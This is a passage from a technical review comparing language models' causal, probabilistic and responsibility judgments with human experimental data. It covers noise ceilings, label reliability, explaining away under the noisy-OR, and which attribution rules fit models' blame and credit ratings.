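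Models did badly on these questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the expected answer to 45% of them, compared with 33% for random guessing. It missed 44 of the 45 ambiguous stories, 24 of the 49 "no" stories and 10 of the 48 "yes" stories. Its instructions were to predict what most people would say, and to answer "ambiguous" if people would split "roughly 50-50". It may be bad at predicting disagreement, but some of these errors are debatable. A model that correctly predicted that 60% of people would say "yes" could reasonably answer "yes" instead of "ambiguous".

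The full task adds 58 questions about necessary and sufficient causes, whose answers don't depend on a vote. Across all 200 questions, GPT-4o and o3-mini both scored 54.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.5%. The two reasoning models did much better than GPT-4o on many of the benchmark's formal tasks, such as counting objects, so the extra reasoning seems to help less here. Disputable labels could also keep all three scores down, because a model can't infer which way a close vote went by reasoning about the question.

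### The highest score a model could reach

The noise ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach, given how much the human answers vary. Suppose a model correctly predicts the percentage of all people who would say "yes" to each of the three stories, and a tester marks it against the majority in a survey of 25. The survey will produce a "no" majority 42% of the time for the 52% story and about 2% of the time for the 70% story. Over many surveys, the model will average about 85%. A tester who expects 100% will wrongly attribute the survey's sampling error to the model.

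Testers can estimate the ceiling for a correlation from the survey itself by a split-half procedure:

1. Randomly divide the people who answered each story into two equal groups.
2. For each story, calculate the percentage of each group that said "yes".
3. Calculate the correlation *r* between the two groups' percentages across all the stories.
4. Calculate 2*r*/(1 + *r*), which is called the Spearman-Brown formula. It corrects for the small size of the half-groups and estimates how well two surveys of the original size would agree.
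5. Repeat with many random divisions and average the results.
6. Take the square root. This is the highest correlation with the survey that a model could be expected to reach.

The square root is needed because the Spearman-Brown figure compares two surveys that both contain sampling error, whereas a perfect model's predictions would contain none. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies this method to people's ratings of how authentic images look.

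For a large collection with equal numbers of stories like the three above and 25 answers to each, the two halves would correlate at about 0.71. The Spearman-Brown formula raises this to 0.83, and the square root of that, 0.91, is the ceiling for a model's correlation. A model with a correlation of 0.88 would be close to the ceiling. With 100 answers per story, the ceiling would be 0.98, and the same model would have more room to improve.

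*How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* warns of a common mistake in using split-half figures for this purpose. Although the 0.83 is a correlation, it is already the share of the variation that a perfect model could explain. Researchers usually square a correlation to find that share, but doing so here would lower the maximum to 0.69 and make a mediocre model look nearly perfect.

A model's answers to the same question can also vary. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how irrelevant text changed models' accuracy on individual questions, and applied the split-half procedure to repeated trials of the same model. The two halves correlated at an average of 0.73 on one benchmark and 0.50 on another. When both human and model answers are noisy, *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* estimates the ceiling as the square root of the product of their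 reliabilities. If the human reliability is 0.83 and the model's is 0.9, the ceiling is 0.86, compared with 0.91 if only the human answers are noisy. Asking the model each question more times raises the ceiling.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of everyday reasoning, compares people and a model more directly. It sets aside one participant at a time and tests whether the average participant or the model gemma-4-12b better predicts that person's answers. This gives people and the model the same target, which majority scoring doesn't.

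None of these methods can detect a problem with the choice of participants. Both halves of a survey come from the same group, so they can agree closely even if people elsewhere would answer differently.

### New stories with old labels

HCR-Bench inherits BIG-Bench Hard's uncertain labels. GPT-4o produced 930 of its 1,093 items by rewriting the stories in 155 earlier items, six versions each. The rewrites kept the expected answers but changed the setting, added irrelevant details and sometimes removed explicit statements, such as the one that both wires had to touch the battery.

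Such changes might not matter to a story on which 96% of people agree, but if only 52% said "yes" to the original, a small shift in opinion would reverse the majority. The researchers read 310 of the rewritten items and found only two that lacked information needed to answer, but they did not survey people about each new story. The four people who tried 100 of the items scored between 60% and 69%. Zhang and colleagues take the low average as a sign that the benchmark is harder than BIG-Bench Hard. It could also mean that some of the old labels no longer match what most people would say, but four people are too few to tell.

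The rewriting also makes the benchmark look more precise than it is. If the 1,093 items were unrelated, a score near 64% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. But if a model tends to get all the versions of a story right or wrong together, the effective number of items is closer to the original 163, and the standard error is nearly 4 points. The gap between GPT-4 (63.8%) and GPT-4o (58.7%) could then easily be due to chance.

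### A procedure that contains the findings

The scores of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B rose by about 12 points when they used Zhang and colleagues' procedure. Telling the other models to think step by step changed their scores by less than three points. The gain is therefore probably real, but it needs careful interpretation because the procedure's rules summarise the same kind of psychological findings that the labels came from.

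In one story, a man tells his gardeners, Alex and Benni, to use only a certain fertiliser. Alex mistakenly tells Benni that it is in the green can, which contains a different chemical. Benni uses the green can, and the plants that receive both chemicals dry out. The expected answer is that Benni did not cause the plants to dry out. Without the procedure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that he did, because the plants would have survived if he hadn't used the can. With the procedure, it reasoned that Benni had broken no norm and didn't know the can held a different chemical, and answered "no".

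The procedure specified how much weight Claude should give the facts of the story. It added no new facts, since Claude had already mentioned Benni's ignorance in its first answer. A model that needs this guidance doesn't share people's judgment in the way that a model reaching the same answer unaided would.

It is also doubtful how well the rules describe people. As the previous section mentioned, they give the expected answer for every rewritten item. Those items kept the causal features and answers of the originals, so the rules must also match the majority on practically all of the 155 originals. Even a perfect theory of causal judgment probably wouldn't do that, because people split almost evenly on about a third of MoCa's stories, which overlap with these, and another survey could reverse some of the majorities. The perfect record therefore suggests that the researchers fitted the rules,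 or their labelling of each story's features, to the answers. They do say they refined the labelling repeatedly.

Some of the rules are loose enough to allow this. When several events were all needed and the event in question neither violated a norm nor was intended, the model has to judge from the order of events which was most responsible. In the fertiliser story, Claude judged Alex's mistake more responsible because it came earlier. In another explanation that Zhang and colleagues publish, a man who slips and knocks over a lamp is more responsible than the other causes because his action came later.

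A fairer test would fix the rules in advance, apply them to stories from experiments that the people who wrote the rules hadn't seen, and compare the results with the percentage of people who said "yes". The procedure can only answer "yes" or "no", so even if it matched the majority on every story, it would miss the human percentages in the three-story example by an average of 27 points.

### Models that vary too little

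In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight psychology experiments, including one by Icard and colleagues on norms and causation, with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b. GPT-4 matched people best overall. But even when a model's answers correlated highly with people's, they tended to show larger effects than people's did, partly because they varied less.

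Too little variation in a model's answers can exaggerate an effect. Suppose 70% of people say "yes" to one version of a story and 40% to another, a difference of 30 points. A model that always gives the majority answer will output "yes" every time for the first version and never for the second, a difference of 100 points.

A model's average ratings can match people's while its standardised effect looks too large, because researchers often divide the difference between averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are. Icard and colleagues' participants rated Billy 2.24 points higher when he broke a rule and the motion detector needed two people. If the standard deviation of their ratings were 2 points, the standardised effect would be about 1.1. A model with the same averages and a standard deviation of 0.5 would have a standardised effect of about 4.5.

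The models in that study are old, but later work has found the same lack of variation. In one experiment in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and models estimated probabilities about men and women. For the men, all of Claude's estimates were at least 95%, compared with half of the human estimates. GPT-4o's estimates also clustered near the top of the scale.

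*From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) proposes that models exaggerate because they leave out the noise in human answers, such as that from inattention. The relationships between personality traits were 1.55 times as strong in a language model's answers as in people's, and adding noise to the model's answers reduced this to 1.12. But noise weakens correlations whatever their source, so this doesn't show why they were too strong. Among the 309 most attentive of the 816 participants, the relationships were only 1.08 times as strong as in the whole group, so inattention seems to explain only a small part of the difference.

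Testers can also make a model's answers more varied by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Almeida and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from the default of 1 to 1.2 because its answers hardly varied in early trials. However, the added variation may not resemble the variation among people. A model that answers "yes" 73% of the time to each of the three stories has the same overall "yes" rate as people, but its answers are just as split on the story where people nearly all agree as on the one that divides them. To detect this, testers need to compare the spread of answers story by story.

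Researchers also need to decide whether they want the model's own judgment or its prediction of other people's. Repeating the question "Did Billy cause it?" shows how much the model's own answer varies, while asking what percentage of people would say "yes" tests how well it predicts their answers. A model could correctly predict that people will split evenly over Billy and still give the same answer itself every time.

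## Comparing probability judgments about a fixed causal structure

People's beliefs about causes also affect how likely they think one event is, given what they know about others. Suppose a burglar alarm goes off, and either a burglary or an earthquake could have triggered it. Both now seem more likely. Then the radio reports an earthquake, and a burglary seems less likely again, because the earthquake accounts for the alarm. Psychologists call this explaining away. People do it, but usually less than simple probability models predict. Several studies have tested whether language models do the same.

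### Eleven questions about two causes

The human answers come from Rehder and Waldmann's (2017) *Failures of explaining away and screening off*. They taught each of 48 New York University undergraduates a set of invented causal links about the weather, the economy or society. In the society story, high urbanisation causes high socio-economic mobility, and so does low interest in religion. Other students learned versions that swapped some of the highs and lows, so that knowledge of real societies couldn't explain the results. All the students learned that each cause could produce the effect on its own.

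The students then answered 11 questions by moving a slider from 0 to 100. Each question gave the values of one or two of the three variables and asked how likely another was. For example, if a society has high mobility and normal interest in religion, how likely is high urbanisation? The students didn't know how common each cause was or how reliably it worked, so no single number is correct.

The pattern of answers is still informative. Call the causes C₁ and C₂ and the effect E. Studies of language models usually measure explaining away as

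P(C₁ | E, not C₂) − P(C₁ | E, C₂)

This measures how much more likely the first cause is when the second is absent than when it is present, given that the effect happened. A positive value indicates explaining away.

The other measure concerns cases where nobody knows whether the effect happened. Before anyone hears an alarm, news of an earthquake says nothing about burglaries. The two causes should be independent, so this difference should be zero:

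|P(C₁ | C₂) − P(C₁ | not C₂)|

The students departed from the expected pattern on both measures. Their explaining-away score was only 0.09, and they thought one cause was more likely when the other was present. Rehder and Waldmann call this tendency the rich-get-richer principle.

### When weak explaining away makes sense

A score of 0.09 looks like a mistake, but it may not be. To see why, it helps to have a model of how the causes combine. The usual choice is the leaky noisy-OR:

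P(E | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − *b*) × (1 − *m*₁)^C₁ × (1 − *m*₂)^C₂

Here C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The strengths *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the probabilities that each cause, when present, produces the effect. The background *b*, also called the leak, is the probability that some unmentioned cause produces it. The effect does not occur only if the background and every cause that is present all fail to produce it. The formula is a probabilistic version of the equation for the flower story.

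Imagine two people, Nora and Tom, who both think each cause has a 50% chance of being present. Nora trusts the description. She sets the background at 0.1 and both strengths at 0.8. Her probabilities for the effect are

- 0.1 with neither cause
- 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82 with one cause
- 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.964 with both.

When the second cause is absent, the effect has probability 0.82 if the first cause is present and 0.1 if it is not. Given that the effect happens, the probability that the first cause is present is therefore 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.1) = 0.89. If the second cause is present, this probability falls to 0.964 / (0.964 + 0.82) = 0.54. Nora's explaining-away score is the difference, 0.35.

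Tom suspects that many other factors affect the outcome. He sets the background at 0.4 and the strengths at 0.5, so his probabilities for the effect are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.85. The same calculation gives 0.7 / 1.1 = 0.64 and 0.85 / 1.55 = 0.55, so the score is 0.09.

| What they know | Question | Nora | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither cause is present | effect? | 10% | 40% |
| one cause is present, the other absent | effect? | 82% | 70% |
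| both causes are present | effect? | 96% | 85% |
| second cause present | first cause? | 50% | 50% |
| second cause absent | first cause? | 50% | 50% |
| effect happened, second cause present | first cause? | 54% | 55% |
| effect happened | first cause? | 66% | 58% |
| effect happened, second cause absent | first cause? | 89% | 64% |
| no effect, second cause present | first cause? | 17% | 33% |
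| no effect | first cause? | 17% | 33% |
| no effect, second cause absent | first cause? | 17% | 33% |

Tom's score matches the students', but he has made no error. He thinks the effect could easily have happened without either cause, just as a real alarm can go off because of a low battery or a cat. Learning that the second cause is absent therefore gives him little reason to suspect the first.

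Unmentioned causes can make explaining away very weak, but they can't reverse it, which limits this defence. With equal strengths and 50% priors, the explaining-away score is positive whenever the square of the effect's probability with one cause exceeds the product of its probabilities with both causes and with neither. The difference is (1 − *b*) × *m*², which is never negative.

Different assumptions about the background or the strengths also can't explain why the students violated independence. Nora and Tom both answer 50% whether or not the second cause is present, and changing those assumptions wouldn't change their answers. Someone could believe that a hidden factor makes both causes more likely, but that adds a link the description doesn't contain.

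The violation also casts some doubt on the charitable reading of the students' weak explaining away. Suppose Nora keeps her other assumptions but thinks the first cause has a 60% chance of being present when the second is, and a 40% chance when it isn't. Her explaining-away score falls from 0.35 to 0.21. If she widens the gap to 67.5% and 32.5%, it falls to 0.09. The students could have reached their score the way Nora did, the way Tom did or by some mixture of the two. In *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) review several proposed explanations, including that people assume causes the description doesn't mention.

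### A first study in two versions

*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gave the 11 questions to four models. Its results changed greatly between the preprint and the conference version. The table shows the rank correlation between each model's answers and people's.

| Model | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 0.37 | 0.76 |
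| Claude 3 Opus | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

Gemini ranked last in the preprint and first in the conference version. The model may have changed, since the conference version specifies Gemini 1.5 Pro and the preprint gives only "Gemini-Pro". The prompts also changed. In the preprint's example, a society without high urbanisation has "low urbanization", while in the conference version it has "normal" urbanisation. The later wording is clearer, because low urbanisation sounds as if it could have its own effects, whereas normal urbanisation is just the absence of the cause. The preprint's example also explains why each cause has its effect, which the conference version's example doesn't.

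Some conclusions also reversed. In the preprint, Gemini and GPT-3.5 violated independence more than people did. In the conference version, only GPT-3.5 did, and the other three models gave answers near 50 whether or not the other cause was present. The preprint concluded that the models relied on their knowledge of economics, weather and society more than people did, but the conference version found no sign of this.

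Both versions also fitted the mutation sampler, a theory of how people arrive at their biased answers. According to the theory, people imagine a situation in which everything is present or everything is absent, then change one thing at each step and keep count of the situations they have imagined. Someone who stops early will have imagined too many situations in which the two causes are present or absent together, which produces both the independence violations and the weak explaining away. The best-fitting number of steps for the students was 3.7. For the models, it was between 2.2 and 5.2 in the preprint and between 26 and 44 in the conference version. The models therefore share the human bias according to the preprint's estimates, but barely have it according to the conference version's.

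All results of this kind may depend on the wording of the prompt. Rewording a prompt can change whether a model's judgments look human, even when humans would probably read both versions the same way.

### One answer that must lie between two others

The conference version also checks for explaining away. Once the effect is known, learning that the second cause is present should make the first less likely, and learning that the second is absent should make the first more likely. None of the four models fully showed both shifts. Gemini showed the first clearly but barely showed the second. GPT-4o showed the second strongly and the first weakly. Claude showed the second strongly but shifted the wrong way on the first, rating one cause more likely when the other was present.

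The task has no correct numbers, but Claude's pattern of answers is wrong under any assumptions. When someone knows only that the effect happened, the second cause may be present or absent, so the probability of the first cause is a weighted average of its probabilities in those two cases and must lie between them. Nora's 66% lies between 54% and 89%. Claude's average answer when it knew only about the effect was lower than its answers for both cases.

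The single formula for explaining away can't detect this, because it leaves out the middle answer. A model that answered 55%, 50% and 90% would score 0.35, the same as Nora, despite the contradiction. The later studies use this formula, so their finding that most models explain away doesn't establish that most models do both parts.

### Later models

Dettki (2025), in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, extended the test in December 2025 to more than 20 models. Some of them appear at several settings, such as GPT-5 with different amounts of reasoning, which makes 30 entries in total. The main results were:

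- 27 of the 30 had a positive explaining-away score, and 24 scored higher than people's 0.09.
- Eight violated independence by more than 0.05 when they answered directly.
- The best models' rank correlation with people was about 0.85.

Chain-of-thought prompting had little effect on models already near 0.85 but helped weaker ones catch up, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rising from about 0.34 to 0.845. It also introduced explaining away in models that had lacked it, but slightly weakened it in some that had shown it strongly, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini. It reduced most of the independence violations but made a few worse, including Claude 3.5 Haiku's.

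Dettki then fitted the noisy-OR to each model's answers. Models with strong explaining away and no independence violation had background probabilities between 0 and 0.1 and causal strengths between 0.75 and 0.99, much like Nora. Models with weak explaining away or an independence violation had backgrounds between 0.15 and 0.62 and strengths between 0.25 and 0.82, like Tom.

To check that the noisy-OR wasn't just flexible enough to fit any answers, Dettki fitted it to ten of the questions and used it to predict the eleventh, repeating this for each question. The predictions explained about 94% of the variation in people's answers and up to 99% in those of the best language models. The first study had found that a causal model fitted several language models' answers better than people's, with correlations of up to 0.88 for the language models and 0.77 for people. But it had fitted each student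 separately, and one person's answers are noisy. When the students are treated as a single respondent, their answers look about as coherent as a typical language model's.

*Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026), cited in earlier sections as *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, tested more than 20 models. It scores how closely a respondent sticks to the stated causes by subtracting the fitted background from the average fitted strength. Nora would score 0.7 and Tom 0.1. Most models scored higher than people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the maximum of 1. Those two models treated the stated causes as almost certain to produce the effect and as almost its only possible causes.

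A few models scored lower than people when answering directly. With chain-of-thought prompting, their scores rose to about the human level or slightly above. Models that already kept closely to the stated causes hardly changed or became slightly less strict.

It is tempting to conclude that people consider unmentioned causes and models ignore them. The evidence is weaker than that, for three reasons.

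The fitted noisy-OR assumes that the causes are independent. When a respondent's judgments violate independence, as the students' did, the fit can account for the resulting weak explaining away only by raising the background or lowering the strengths. A high fitted background may therefore partly reflect the rich-get-richer bias. The question about the effect when neither cause is present is more direct evidence of the background, because under the noisy-OR its answer is *b*.

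The students also used a slider that started at 50, while the models typed a number. If the students didn't move the slider far enough, their answers would look less certain than they were. Their average answers spanned 66 points, compared with 95 for GPT-4o in the first study. The slider probably isn't the whole explanation, because Nora's answers span 86 points, and compressing them towards 50 until they spanned 66 would lower her explaining-away score only from 0.35 to 0.27.

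Finally, the prompts didn't say whether to consider other causes. A model that ignores them might be treating the question as a puzzle that states everything relevant, and might answer quite differently about a real alarm. A tester could check this by adding a sentence like "other things can also cause this" for half of the respondents, both human and machine. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a study in which similar information affected people's answers to a well-known problem about breast cancer screening. People tend to overlook how rare the disease is, but they did so less when the problem mentioned that benign cysts can also cause a positive result.

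### Meaningless names and irrelevant text

A model might do well on these questions because its training data included text about urbanisation and mobility, or about Rehder and Waldmann's experiment. To test this, the 2026 study replaced the variable names in some prompts with random strings of ten characters. A prompt might contain the statement "High u8jzPde0Ig causes weak epfJBd0Kh8", followed by the same 11 questions. The study also added irrelevant text to some prompts, either Latin filler or sentences from one of the other cover stories. Crossing these two changes with direct and chain-of-thought prompting gave eight conditions.

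Dettki's 2025 thesis, *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models*, describes the models' reasoning as largely preserved when the variables were renamed, though the 2026 study notes that it shifted for many models. Adding irrelevant text did more harm. The noisy-OR fitted the answers less well, especially when the variables also had meaningless names, and more models violated independence, although still less than people had with the ordinary text. Chain-of-thought prompting reversed much of this harm.

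Gemini 2.5 Pro's probability judgments followed nearly the same pattern in all eight conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's pattern varied widely when it answered directly, but much less when it reasoned in writing first.

These results are good evidence that the stronger models apply the stated structure instead of recalling facts about economies or societies. No people answered the altered questions, so the results don't show whether the models are more or less robust than people. Students might do much worse with variables named u8jzPde0Ig and epfJBd0Kh8 than with ones about cities and religion. If so, a model whose answers stayed the same would resemble people less on the altered questions than on the original ones.

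### How a high correlation can miss the biases

The best models' correlation of 0.85 with people is compatible with the finding that most models lack both human biases, because the biases affect only a few comparisons, while the correlation covers the order of all the answers. Much of that order is easy to get right, since nearly everyone thinks the effect is likely when both causes are present and thinks a cause is unlikely when the effect didn't happen.

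The biases have little effect on the score, as Nora and Tom show. Her explaining away is four times as strong as his, yet the rank correlation between their answers in the table is 0.93. If Tom also had the other human bias, his two answers of 50% might become 60% when the second cause is present and 40% when it is absent. He would then have weak explaining away and a large independence violation, while Nora has neither. Their answers would still correlate at 0.88, which is higher than the best correlation between a language model and people.

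It is also unclear why model scores stop at about 0.85. Dettki's thesis calls this figure "the apparent upper bound given human response variability", so it may be the noise ceiling. But several models could also reach the same score because they all differ from people in the same way, for instance by explaining away too strongly. Comparing the judgments of two random halves of the 48 students would help to separate these possibilities. If the halves agreed closely enough to put the ceiling at 0.95, the gap between 0.85 and 0.95 would reflect a real difference between models and people.

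Anyone testing whether a model shares or avoids human biases should therefore measure each bias directly and report the correlation separately.

### Causal strength in chains and forks

People also seem to misjudge the strength of a causal link depending on what surrounds it. In *Chain Versus Common Cause*, Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues (2024) asked 323 people questions such as how likely it is that more loan defaults lead to more inflation. Some had read about a chain, in which high interest rates lead to loan defaults, which lead to inflation. Others had read about a fork, in which one cause has two separate effects, or about the single link alone. The link in the question was the same each time, so people should have judged it equally strong.

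People rated the same cause 8.7 points higher in a chain than in a fork, and 7.5 points higher in a chain than alone. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that the middle event in a chain looks like part of a reliable mechanism. But the effect isn't certain. Both differences were statistically significant, but the Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, were 0.71 and 0.86. Values just below 1 slightly favour no effect.

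The researchers then put the same questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Luminous Supreme Control, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha. They varied the temperature (the randomness setting) from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and collected 100 answers to each question at each setting. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4's ratings did not differ between chains and forks. The gap between the two sets of ratings was closest to the human gap at temperatures between 1.0 and 1.9.

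Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that the models have a similar bias and that people could therefore pick it up from language. The averages support this only in part:

| Description | Models' average rating |
|---|---|
| chain | 67.6 |
| fork | 64.9 |
| single link | 55.1 |

The models rated chains about 3 points higher than forks, a third of the human difference. They also rated forks almost 10 points higher than the single link, whereas people's ratings of those two did not reliably differ. The models' main tendency was to give higher ratings to any description with three variables.

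The researchers' method of comparing temperatures adds another problem. They measured how far the chain ratings would have to move, on average, to match the fork ratings. This distance is never negative, and it grows when the ratings are scattered at random. Two sets of 100 numbers drawn at random from the whole scale would be about 4 points apart even if the model had no preference. Part of the improved match at high temperatures may therefore be noise. Choosing the best of 21 settings after seeing the human data would improve the match further. The studies by Dettki and colleagues avoid this choice by fixing the temperature at zero wherever a model allows it, but this leaves only one typical answer per question to compare with the varied answers of 48 people.

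### What one structure leaves untested

Dettki and colleagues' results all concern two causes that can each produce the same effect. A model could do well on this structure by learning the simple rule that when one cause is present, the other becomes less likely. The models the researchers name, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier.

The rule fails if the effect needs both causes. Suppose the two together produce it with a strength of 0.8, neither does anything alone, and the background is 0.1. Given the effect, the first cause has a probability of 0.5 if the second is absent and 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.1) = 0.89 if it is present, so the explaining-away score is −0.39. The same change in structure reversed people's judgments about Billy and the motion detector. Testing a model on both structures could show whether its answers depend on the causal structure or only on the rule.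 Researchers have also tested people, but not yet these models, on causes that prevent an effect, on networks with more than three variables and on quantities that vary by degree.

The 11 questions also involve only observation. Inferring a cause from its effect resembles abduction, the first step in working out a counterfactual, but none of the questions is about what would happen if someone changed something. If a technician sets off the alarm to test it, the noise is not evidence of a burglary or an earthquake, so neither cause can explain away the other. A model that still raised its estimate of a burglary would have learned which events go together without learning what an intervention does. Researchers could test for this by asking each question twice, once about an effect that simply happened and once about an effect that someone deliberately produced.

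## Finding the rule behind judgments of responsibility

A model can agree with people while following a different rule. To find out which rule a respondent follows, researchers list several rules that could produce the answers and choose cases where those rules disagree. They then see which rule predicts the answers best. The noisy-OR fits described earlier instead assume one kind of rule and estimate its settings.

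The clearest contests between rules concern responsibility, which is related to causation but not the same thing.

### Cause, responsibility and blame

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that separates the two. During an artillery exercise, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings and lets a platoon leader choose. The platoon leader picks building A, knowing that workers are cleaning inside. A soldier who also knows this carries out the order, and the strike injures the workers.

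All three people helped cause the injuries. But the general didn't know about the workers, which is a reason to hold the general less responsible. The soldier knew but was under orders, which may make the soldier less blameworthy, even if still partly responsible. Yu and colleagues take their definitions from attribution theory, the psychology of how people explain each other's behaviour. On this account, people are responsible only for outcomes they helped cause, and deserve blame only for outcomes they are responsible for. But someone can help cause an outcome without being responsible for it, or be responsible without deserving blame.

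Responsibility also comes in degrees. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of psychological research, describes a formula by Chockler and Halpern. An event's responsibility for an outcome is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the event made a difference to the outcome. In the earlier case of the two arsonists, if the fire needs both matches, N is 0 and each match has a responsibility of 1. If either match is enough, the other match would have to be removed before this one made a difference, so N is 1 and each match has a responsibility of 1/2.

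The review also describes an early study in which Gerstenberg and Lagnado had people play a triangle-counting game in groups and then rate each player's responsibility for the result. A modified version of Chockler and Halpern's formula predicted the ratings better than both a simple counterfactual rule and a rule based on how far each player's count was from the correct number.

### Seven rules for one game

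*Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare language models with people. In its imaginary game show, two players try to lift a box together. A player's strength, from 1 to 10, is the most force that player can exert. Effort is the percentage of that strength the player uses, so the force exerted is strength times effort. The lift succeeds if the players' combined force is at least the weight of the box.

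Respondents see all these numbers and the result. They then rate, from 0 to 10, how much each player deserves blame for a failure or credit for a success. The researchers compared the ratings with seven rules.

Three rules depend only on what the player actually contributed:

- **Force:** players who exert more force get more credit and less blame.
- **Strength:** stronger players get more credit and more blame.
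- **Effort:** players who try harder get more credit and less blame.

Three depend on what the players could have done:

- **Own alternatives:** players get more blame or credit the more likely they were to change the result by trying harder (after a failure) or less hard (after a success).
- **Partner's alternatives:** players get less blame or credit the more likely their partner was to change the result.
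- **Both alternatives:** the average of the own-alternatives and partner's-alternatives rules.

The combined rule is the average of the effort rule and the both-alternatives rule.

Suppose Mia has a strength of 4 and uses 75% of it, while Leo has a strength of 10 and uses 30%. Each exerts a force of 3. The box weighs 8, so they fall short by 2.

Mia could have added only 1 more, so her chance of changing the result by trying harder is 0. Leo needed a force of 5, which takes 50% effort. In steps of 1%, there are 70 effort levels above his actual 30%, and 51 of them (50% to 100%) would have lifted the box. His chance is therefore 51/70, or about 0.73. The table shows how much blame each rule gives them on a scale from 0 to 1.

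| Rule | Mia | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Strength | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Effort | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Own alternatives | 0 | 0.73 |
| Partner's alternatives | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Both alternatives | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Combined | 0.19 | 0.78 |

The force rule gives them equal blame, but the other six rules all give Leo more, so this case can't distinguish those six from each other. To help distinguish them, suppose both players use 50% effort, their strengths are 4 and 8, and the box again weighs 8. The force rule then gives the weaker player more blame, the effort rule gives the two equal blame, and the both-alternatives rule gives the stronger player more.

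### Which rules fit people and models

Xiang and colleagues used 55 scenarios in which the two players had the same strength, the same effort or the same force. They tested 2024 versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and took the human answers from an earlier experiment.

| Players had the same | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| strength | more credit and less blame for the player who tried harder | the same, except that GPT-4o-mini blamed both equally |
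| effort | about equal credit and blame | more credit for the stronger player, more blame for the weaker |
| force | more credit for the weaker player, more blame for the stronger | about equal credit and blame |

The models' answers match the force rule in almost every row. People's ratings across all scenarios fitted the combined rule best, with correlations of 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes. The next table gives the models' correlations with people's ratings and with two of the rules.

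| Model | Result | People | Force rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | failure | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4 | success | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | failure | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | success | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | failure | −0.11 | 0.35 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | success | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

GPT-4's judgments of failures show that it doesn't assign responsibility as people do. Someone who tested it only on successes might conclude otherwise, because its judgments of those have a correlation of 0.90 with people's.

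The models had to answer with a number without writing out any reasoning. This might explain why they neglected what the players could have done, since working out a figure like 51/70 takes several steps. It doesn't explain why they neglected effort, because the prompt stated each player's effort as plainly as the force.

A second experiment used the same scenarios but asked how large a bonus each player should get. Xiang, Landy and colleagues had already studied how people give these bonuses in *People reward others based on their willingness to exert effort*. People's bonuses correlated with the effort rule's predictions at 0.98 for failures and 0.97 for successes, while the force rule again best fitted the answers of all three models. After failures, GPT-4o agreed with people much more about bonuses (0.70) than about blame (0.20). Force approximates effort better than it approximates the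 combined rule, which also depends on what the players could have done.

### Why the models look more human after a success

Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues extended the responsibility test to ten models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba in *Actual or counterfactual?*. All ten models' judgments correlated highly with people's on successes, and differences appeared mainly on failures. Among each company's models, the larger ones tended to agree more with people about failures, but the force rule still fitted most of them best.

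The researchers suggest that models may be worse at imagining how a failure could have been a success than how a success could have been a failure. But the game could produce much of this pattern even if a model treated successes and failures the same way.

Suppose Mia and Leo exert the same forces as before on a box that weighs only 5, and lift it with 1 to spare. Mia could have used any of 75 lower effort levels (0% to 74%), and the lift would have failed at 50 of them. For Leo, it would have failed at 20 of 30. Each therefore had a 2/3 chance of changing the result, so they get equal credit under the both-alternatives rule, as they do under the force rule.

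This happens whenever two players exert the same force and succeed. Apart from rounding, and with negative values counted as zero, the chances are:

- after a success, 1 − (surplus force ÷ the player's force)
- after a failure, 1 − (missing force ÷ the player's unused strength)

After a success, the chance depends on force but not on strength or effort. After a failure, it depends on how much strength the player held back, which can't be determined from force alone. A model that used only force would therefore match the both-alternatives rule much better on successes, and its judgments would also look more human on them.

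GPT-4 fits this explanation. The force rule predicts its ratings fairly well for both successes and failures, but its agreement with people drops sharply for failures. Smaller models seem to have an additional problem, because even the force rule predicts their blame ratings poorly. Qwen2.5-7B's blame ratings had a correlation of −0.78 with the rule's predictions, which means it tended to give *more* blame to players who exerted more force. It may have answered the blame question as if it were about credit.

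The successes also provide little evidence that models use force. The both-alternatives rule fitted GPT-4o's credit ratings better than the force rule (0.72 versus 0.58), and for most of the other models the two rules' fits were within a few hundredths of each other. A tester could find such overlaps in advance by correlating the rules' predictions across the planned scenarios, separately for successes and failures.

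### Rules that nobody tested

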